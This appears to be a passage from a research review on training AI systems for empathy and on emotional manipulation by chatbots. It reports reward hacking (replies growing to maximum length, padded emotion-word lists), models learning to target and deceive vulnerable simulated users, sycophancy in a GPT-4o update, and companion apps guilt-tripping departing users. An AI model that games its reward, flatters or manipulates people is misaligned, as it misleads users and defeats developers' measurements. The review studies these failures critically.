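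Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion weights, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. In the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, the average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, compared with 82.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which the training hadn't covered, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. The model's results on a mathematics test hardly changed.

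However, the reward and the test came from the same simulator design, and by default DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both. The result shows that the trained model could raise the emotion scores DeepSeek-V3 gave in new scenarios, but not that it would please Marta. Wang and colleagues report no test with human users.

They call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from the simulator's written reasoning. In mathematics, though, a reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer against the correct one. Written reasoning may make the emotion score more reliable, but not necessarily more valid.

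Wang and colleagues address validity in one sentence, saying that the score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, the psychotherapy questionnaire described earlier, and with ratings of empathy in single replies. They give no figures. If a language model filled in the questionnaire for the simulated user, the correlation would show mainly that two model-written measures agree. Even a high correlation with real people's answers would need checking again after training, since a model can learn to raise the score without raising what the questionnaire measures. To test this directly, people would talk to the model before and after training, without knowing which version they had, and fill in the questionnaire each time.

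The hidden intentions suggest one way a higher score might not serve a person's interests. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. The instructions for updating the score concern whether a reply fits what the person wants, and don't mention whether it is true. Even if the daughter had ignored a call from the hospital, "You did nothing wrong" could raise her score. But the reward doesn't favour flattery in every scenario, since in 132 of them the user wants either help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong.

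During training the model used more praise and more of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. They describe this as a move towards genuine empathy and point out that the higher scores didn't depend on longer replies, which makes length an unlikely shortcut. The model could still have raised its score through praise, and they can't rule that out with this evidence because DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the replies and judged how much each kind helped.

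Wang and colleagues also built a more reserved simulated user, who reacted well to 33% of supportive replies instead of 52%. With this user, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A harder test should produce lower scores, so the fall alone doesn't mean the model had overfitted to the easier user. Models trained with the reserved user did worse with both users than models trained with the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model gets too little positive feedback from a reserved user to learn what works.

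### The best of a hundred replies

A simple calculation shows how a proxy can fail even when it partly measures the right thing. Suppose a reply's score is the sum of two independent parts, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

score = benefit + pleasingness

Benefit is how much the reply helps the reader, and pleasingness is everything else that raises the score, such as flattery. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. If both parts follow bell curves, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

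2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

The two parts contribute equally on average, so about 1.8 of this is benefit. If pleasingness is harmless, picking the top reply helps the reader a lot, though only half as much as the score suggests.

Suppose each unit of pleasingness removes 1.5 units of benefit to the reader, perhaps because flattery stops her from calling her brother. The winning reply gives her 1.8 units of benefit but takes away about 2.7, leaving her 0.9 worse off than a randomly chosen reply would. She loses out whenever a unit of pleasingness removes more than one unit of benefit, and choosing from more replies increases the loss.

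A developer could discover this problem in advance, because the score would correlate negatively with the reader's net benefit (about −.20). The problem is harder to notice when small amounts of pleasingness do little harm and large amounts do a lot. Suppose the harm is the square of pleasingness, so that both very cold and gushing replies do harm. The score then correlates positively with net benefit (.41). The table compares the winning reply with a random one.

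| Replies to choose from | Average winning score | Part that is benefit | Net change if each unit costs 1.5 | Net change if the cost is squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

In the last column, the score keeps rising as selection gets stronger, even though mild selection helps readers and strong selection harms them. A study of ordinary messages would have found a fairly strong correlation between the score and readers' outcomes, and would have missed this harm. Reinforcement learning differs from picking the best of a batch, but it also optimizes strongly for the score, so a developer should check real readers' outcomes repeatedly during training.

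### Shortcuts that models have found

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, encountered such shortcuts while training a companion model with 32 billion weights. One of the reward models they tried, WorldPM, gives each reply a single score. After they trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, it scored the better one higher in 98% of test pairs. But when they used it as the reward, the companion's replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few training steps. WorldPM had learned to favour length itself because the better replies in its training pairs were usually longer.

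A second reward was for sounding human. One judge was given only the reply, and correctly told human from machine writing about 91% of the time, both on an ordinary test and on a set of difficult examples. Another judge was also given the conversation so far, and scored 89% on the ordinary test and 31% on the difficult examples. Only the second judge was usable as a reward, because training with the first produced natural-sounding replies that made little sense in the conversation. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples was a poor guide to how well a judge worked as a reward.

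Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies for WorldPM's length problem. Comparing each reply with a fixed reference reply, instead of scoring it alone, delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a yes-or-no reward instead of a finely graded one also delayed it. Their final empathy judge reasons in words before it compares a reply with the reference. With this judge, the companion's reward rose steadily without the sharp growth in length. They trained the judge by reinforcement learning too, and had to reward sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts, because otherwise the judge's reward soon levelled off while its accuracy on new examples fell.

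The finished companion, Echo-N1, beat the original model in 80% of comparisons on a private empathy test. It also succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original succeeded in none. But its score fell from 45.45 to 34.55 on a private test of basic conversational skills, such as recalling what the user has said and keeping track of who is who. Marta would need a companion with these skills, because one that consoles her well could still forget which of her parents died. The drop came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned from example dialogues, and reinforcement learning recovered part of it.

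Zhang and colleagues criticise simulators of the kind used in RLVER because one model both plays the user and scores the conversation. They separated these roles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference replies for Echo-N1's training, helped produce the examples for its empathy judge, and was the main judge in the final tests. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a closer match to the kind of reply Gemini scores highly.

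The same problem arises with much simpler measures. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips, without limiting it to a fixed list of words. Their metric treated synonyms as one answer, so repeating an emotion in other words did not lower the score, and each added word was another chance to match a correct label. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words.

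Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever the model gave more words than there were correct labels. One version was:

penalty = number of correct labels / number of words given

If the correct labels are "sad" and "relieved" and the model lists six emotions, its reward shrinks to a third. This penalty closes one loophole the researchers had noticed, where the model could list extra emotions to include the correct ones. A developer who rewards condolences for sounding sad could expect the model to use too many emotion words in a similar way, and would need a different penalty for any other loophole that appeared.

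### Does warmth make models less accurate?

A model can also change in ways the score doesn't measure. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models (continued their training) on the warmer replies, without using a reward. The models ranged from Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

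The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The table shows how this increase changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
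|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

So Marta is the kind of user the warm models did worst with. If she wrote that she was heartbroken and thought her father's medicine had killed him, a warm model would be more likely than the original to wrongly agree with her.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have done this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models kept most of their general abilities, and the difference in errors remained after adjusting for answer length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

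Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused much of the decline. They trained three models with about 8 billion weights on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version used ChatGPT's original replies and another used warm rewrites. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that had warm answers and resembled the test tasks. These are the average shares of correct answers across the three models.

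| Training | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 56% | 64% |
| Original ChatGPT replies | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Warm rewrites of those replies | 71% | 50% | 59% |
| Warm answers to tasks like those in the tests | 76% | 55% | 64% |

The models lost about as much accuracy when trained on the original replies as on the warm ones, and hardly any when trained on warm answers to suitable tasks. So warmth doesn't seem to explain the small models' decline on these three tests.

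Both papers may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with 32 billion weights or more, while Shi and colleagues used small ones, which may forget more during fine-tuning. The controls also differed. A cold rewrite may make a model more direct, which would offset some of the damage from fine-tuning on the conversations. An experiment that trained large models on the original replies, then tested them on sad users with false beliefs, would help settle the question.

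Shi and colleagues also criticise the automatic warmth score used in the earlier paper. It matched people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathic only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters less for the main result because Ibrahim and colleagues separately confirmed with human raters that their warm models sounded warmer, and because warmth can differ from empathy.

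Emotional messages can reduce a model's accuracy even without warmth training. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

### Training on what users like

Using real people's ratings as the reward avoids the question of whether a simulated user resembles real users. But people can like a reply that is bad for them. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes research by Sharma and co-authors, who found that replies matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training on such ratings can make a model less truthful.

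In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and co-authors trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Safety training or a model judge that filtered out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

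An average rating can hide this. If 98% of users are one point better off and 2% are ten points worse off, the average still rises by 0.78 points. Developers need to look at the worst-affected users separately.

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

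Trials with a small number of users had gone well before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own.

Later work suggests that the problem is wider than one update. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* cites a 2026 study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Carefully filtering the training examples may not be enough to prevent sycophancy, according to two other 2026 studies cited in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026). One study used preferences between replies as training data, and the other used example replies.

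### Keeping accuracy in the reward

A developer can try to train for warmth while holding accuracy fixed. One way is to multiply the two:

reward = warmth × accuracy

The reward is warmth multiplied by accuracy, which is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose Marta asks whether she can take her father's leftover sleeping tablets with wine. A warm reply that wrongly says yes might score 0.9 for warmth, but its reward is 0. A curt, correct warning with a warmth of 0.4 gets 0.4, and a warm, correct one gets 0.9. The method only works for questions whose answers someone can check, such as the one about the tablets. It wouldn't help if Marta asked whether her brother neglected their father.

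Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together but didn't test this. Shi and colleagues tried a related approach, fine-tuning on examples whose tone matched the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. They compared this with using warm answers to all the same questions.

The comparison partly contradicts their paper's title. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the three original models averaged .50. Those with a tone suited to each task averaged .52, but those that were warm everywhere averaged .35, each scoring below its counterpart. So indiscriminate warmth did seem to reduce honesty, though it left factual knowledge almost intact.

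Neither approach reduced sycophancy much. On a forced-choice test, the original models avoided siding with the user in only 4% to 6% of cases, and matching the tone to the task raised this to between 6% and 10%. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in one preliminary experiment, rewarding empathy, length and general quality. This made Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts, as one would expect if the reward doesn't include correct answers.

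Assistants that complete tasks such as bookings provide the clearest example of a combined reward. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a system when a simulated user's next message was positive and, separately, when the system completed the task. They tested it with both people and simulated users. Task success and users' ratings of the experience improved overall, but the effect on how accurately the system conveyed information varied between versions. The method suits bookings because a program can check whether the task succeeded, but there is no equivalent check for a condolence.

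Penalising sycophancy can also go too far. A model could avoid agreeing with Marta's accusation against her brother by ignoring how exhausted she is. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score sycophancy and this lack of empathy separately, in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for agreement. One score measures whether the model changes its position without good reason, flatters the user or hides its conclusion. The other measures whether it acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user.

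The researchers tested eight widely used models. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user, and when told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke failures and, where possible, kept those on which another model had already failed, so the results don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use. But a developer who rewarded only low sycophancy could count a colder model as an improvement.

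## When does emotional appeal become manipulation?

An emotional appeal becomes manipulation when it works through a false impression, or through pressure that gives readers no good reason to comply. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but none of the main definitions depends on how strongly the reader feels, so an appeal from a charity can make readers cry and still be honest, while a message that only makes them curious can be manipulative.

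### Three messages

Suppose Marta gets three messages in the weeks after the funeral. The first is her colleague's condolence, which this time he wrote himself and meant. The second is from a hospice charity: "Last winter Peter, 71, spent his last night in a hospital corridor because our ward was full. Please give £30 towards another bed." The third comes from a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. When Marta tells it at eleven at night that she is going to bed, it replies, "Already? I'll be so lonely without you."

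The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes rival definitions, one of which is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but none of Marta's messages, because she reads each one and decides what to do. If bypassing reason means any influence other than argument, the definition covers all three of her messages, along with graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Treating emotion as part of reason doesn't help much, because we would still need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative.

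Other philosophers define manipulation as covert influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition would cover a condolence from someone who secretly wanted Marta's support for a promotion. But the companion's message is an obvious attempt to make her stay. She may not realise that the company earns more from longer chats, so the company's motive could be hidden even though the pressure isn't. Yet people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative when the motive is plain.

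In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. The companion's message fits this definition well because it plays on a bereaved woman's loneliness, or on her reluctance to be rude. The condolence is about the same grief but isn't written to get anything from her. The charity is a harder case because compassion for a dying man isn't a weakness. But a charity that found Marta's name in the death notices and wrote to her the day after the funeral would be taking advantage of her grief.

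The trickery account broadens the idea of deception to include any attempt to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Marta's sadness about her father fits, and so does her pity for Peter if his story is true. Guilt about closing an app doesn't fit, because a language model does no work on her conversation between her messages and nothing is waiting for her. However, the trickery account has trouble with nagging, which can wear people down without misleading them.

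Michael Klenk criticises the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. He defines manipulators as careless in a specific way: they use whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A manipulator may still care about the person's interests. For example, a doctor who frightens a patient into a useful operation may care a great deal about the patient's health but very little about giving him reasons.

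Klenk's definition is useful for software because it doesn't require an intention to exploit anyone. Suppose a developer has a program try many replies to "goodnight" and keep the one that leads to the longest conversations. The program might end up with "I'll be so lonely" even though nobody planned it. Some philosophers would say this isn't manipulation because a program has no intentions, or is manipulation only in a looser sense. Another option is to blame the developer for not taking enough care to prevent it.

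### The same tears for a true story and a false one

Now suppose that the charity invented Peter. The words of the letter are the same, so a word list, a classifier or a model judge that sees only the text will give it the same score as before. Marta still believes the letter, so her pity, ratings and bodily signals don't change either. None of these measures shows whether the appeal is honest or deceptive.

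To tell the messages apart, we need to know other things about them:

| | Condolence | Charity appeal | Companion's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To comfort Marta | To raise money for beds | To prolong the chat |
| Truth | The colleague is sorry | Depends on whether Peter existed and his case is typical | Nothing is waiting for her |
| Openness | He has no hidden purpose | It asks for money openly | It presents a business interest as a friend's need |
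| Marta's own goals | It asks nothing of her | She may be glad to give | She wanted to go to bed |

Chatbots other than companion apps also claim to have feelings. *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes an investigation by Germany's federation of consumer organisations. Meta AI claimed to remember a lovely moment in the kitchen when the user was eating soup and it was thinking of salad and dessert. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that they themselves were sad or happy. Such a claim could be false without being an attempt to get anything from the user, so the table lists aim and truth separately.

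Manipulation isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in drama may not be wrong at all. Someone who opens a tragedy has usually agreed to let the author make them sad, whereas Marta didn't agree to let an app make her feel guilty about going to bed.

### What companion apps say when people leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied replies much like the one Marta got. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewell phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. In long conversations the share could exceed 50%, so the most engaged users often signal that they are about to leave.

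The researchers next audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers independently coded them for emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31%.

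The audit doesn't show whether anyone intended these replies. Some of the apps offer a huge range of characters, and a user who picks a possessive vampire may want him to object when she leaves. The audit also used only simulated users, so it didn't measure how real people react.

To find that out, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each person then sent a goodbye message and got one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read an exchange from a fictional app containing one of these replies or a blander neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the audit and the two experiments.

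| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
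| "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline claim that they raised engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero to begin with. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about 82 extra seconds on average.

The neutral reply may also have made the effect look larger. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer, even when it comes from a friend who really does have one more thing to say. A fairer comparison would add a reply that continues the conversation for an honest reason, such as reminding the user of something they had asked about.

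Many people stayed without wanting to. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Others were polite, even when the chatbot described grabbing their arm. One person said they might come back, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another told the needy version of the chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

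Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply were more curious than those who got the neutral one (about 68 versus 51 out of 100), but both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally (about 57). The tactic worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of chat. Tracking enjoyment would not have shown a developer the problem, and the extra time in the app would have looked like an improvement.

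A company couldn't reliably detect the problem from cancellations either. People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but "one more thing", the most effective tactic, didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. It was also one of the least damaging to the fictional company. The reply closest to the one Marta got, "I exist solely for you", put many people off and kept them for the shortest time of the five.

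### Counting attempts and counting effects

A message can be manipulative even if it fails, so a test needs to measure attempts and effects separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) did this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them, or read cards with arguments for one side.

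In one version, the model's instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. To measure attempts, a model judge read the public policy conversations and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
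- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The researchers recorded whether people's opinions changed and whether they acted on them, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus payment. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive on several measures than the cards used for comparison. The two versions didn't differ significantly from each other, even though one used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies.

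People tended to change less in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were both associated with more change, but the same caution applies. The researchers didn't adjust these results for the number of comparisons they made.

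The measure of effects doesn't distinguish people convinced by a good argument from people who were tricked, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy. The results varied between countries and topics, with the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health, so they are a poor guide to companionship, which the study didn't cover.

Simulated users make testing cheaper. In *CogManip* (2026), GPT-4o plays the user in conversations with 13 models, and another copy of GPT-4o judges how manipulative the models were. DarkBench, an earlier test that Akbulut and colleagues describe, checks for design patterns such as flattery and attempts to retain the user. Such tests can count attempts at manipulation, but they involve no real person whose beliefs or plans could change. Simulation may also distort the count, since Gemini used manipulative tactics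 more often in Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations than with real people.

### What happens over weeks and months

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), an earlier project led by De Freitas, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this partly to users feeling heard. A company could therefore offer a helpful conversation that still ends with a manipulative goodbye.

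The effects over several weeks are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. On average they became slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

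In the randomised trial of warm and cool models by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier, participants also rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions. Over the month, it rose with all versions, but faster with the warm ones, even as people found those less engaging. The warm versions also increased people's wish for AI companionship in the future.

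Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which can be a sign of dependence. They point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows. But in the trial, attachment grew without any detectable benefit to health. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

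Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later whether they had carried on. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming among the 183 participants. Continued use alone is therefore weak evidence of addiction, since people also keep up pastimes that cause little concern. But people who are assigned a companion may respond differently from those who seek one out.

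Surveys can reach people who chose an AI companion themselves, but they are much worse at showing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. The chatbot may have displaced friends, but someone whose friends had moved away could also have become unhappy and then turned to the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who dropped out, but this can't fully make up for the missing 63%.

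Researchers often use the language of addiction, although *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic roleplay. These reactions resembled withdrawal, but people also grieve when they lose something they love, and that grief doesn't by itself mean they were addicted.

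Some users report serious harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 283 people with mental health problems. Their bad experiences with companion chatbots included attempts to manipulate them, social withdrawal and regret. These reports show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are or whether the chatbots caused the harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that dependence and displacement are documented in some groups, but that nobody has measured their causal effect across the population. It finds stronger evidence of short-term benefits from chatbots that deliver structured therapy than from companion chatbots.

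Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to find out when an attachment to a chatbot becomes dangerous. Lindahl (2026) writes in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that they are reading court documents about alleged harms and simulating conversations between chatbots and users. They hadn't reported results by November 2026. Court documents can show how a relationship escalated, but they include only cases that ended badly. To learn which early signs predict harm, the team would also need conversations that began the same way and ended well.

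### What a test of manipulation should ask

To test whether the companion's "I'll be so lonely" manipulates people, a developer could randomly give some users this reply and others a plain "Goodnight", then measure their feelings and four other things.

The developer could first check whether users' beliefs are accurate by asking them what happens to the companion while they are away. If more people in the "lonely" group think it waits for them, the message has misled them. This matters even if they enjoy the conversation, because they are choosing how to spend the evening based on something false.

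Next, the developer could explain how the message works and ask whether people accept it: "We chose this reply because it makes people stay longer. Are you happy for us to keep using it?" A donor may not mind learning that a charity chose Peter's true story because it moves readers. Some companion users may not mind either, if they enjoy the pretence. But almost any message can sound sinister when someone explains the strategy behind it, so the developer should also explain the plain "Goodnight" to the other group and compare the answers.

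Regret takes longer to measure. The developer could ask people the next morning, and again a month later, whether they wish they had stopped sooner. Regret is most useful alongside a check on beliefs, because people can regret a good decision, such as an honest donation made just before an unexpected bill, or be content with one based on a lie they never discovered.

Finally, the developer can compare what people did with what they had planned. At the start of each chat, users could say how long they want to talk or how much they are willing to spend. Suppose both groups plan to chat for 20 minutes, but those who get "Goodnight" stay for 26 and those who get "I'll be so lonely" stay for 31:

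extra time caused by the message = (31 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 5 minutes

Without the "Goodnight" group, the developer would blame the message for all 11 minutes.

But a good message can also change people's plans. If Marta had mentioned earlier that she had taken sleeping tablets with wine, "Before you go, please call a doctor" might keep her up for half an hour, which would change her plans more than the plea would. But the warning would be true, and she would almost certainly approve of it afterwards.

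### What the law asks for

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect of the technique, so the ban can apply without proof of intent. A related ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't mention grief or loneliness by name.

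De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the Act's description of manipulative techniques. Their experiments are good evidence that the tactics change behaviour, but spending 82 extra seconds with a chatbot is hardly significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that inflicting such harm on participants would be unethical, so experiments will rarely provide evidence of it. Nicolaus reports that European law has so far offered little protection against emotional manipulation by chatbots.

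Other rules focus on disclosure and protecting children. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and tell them again that the chatbot isn't human. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 (AIBM, 2025), proposed banning AI companions for minors.

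Disclosure wouldn't have helped Marta much, because she already knew her companion was a program. The reminder "You are talking to AI" doesn't directly correct the message "I'll be so lonely without you", and none of the Californian duties above would prevent the app from sending that message. Measuring users' beliefs could show whether the reminder makes them less likely to think the companion misses them.

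The measures could serve as evidence for different parts of a case under Article 5:

| What a case must show | Useful evidence | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | The messages, the developer's instructions and tests of whether users were misled | A high emotion score |
| A decision people wouldn't otherwise have made | A randomised comparison with a neutral message, including people's prior plans | Long sessions alone |
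| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Money lost, missed sleep or work, and worsening health, compared with similar people who didn't get the messages | Sadness when a chat ends |

Companies may already hold some of the best evidence. A company that tests different goodbye messages on randomly chosen users can see which one keeps people longest, and its records might also show how much those users spent and how late they stayed online. A regulator with access to this data could look for harm in real use without running a harmful experiment.
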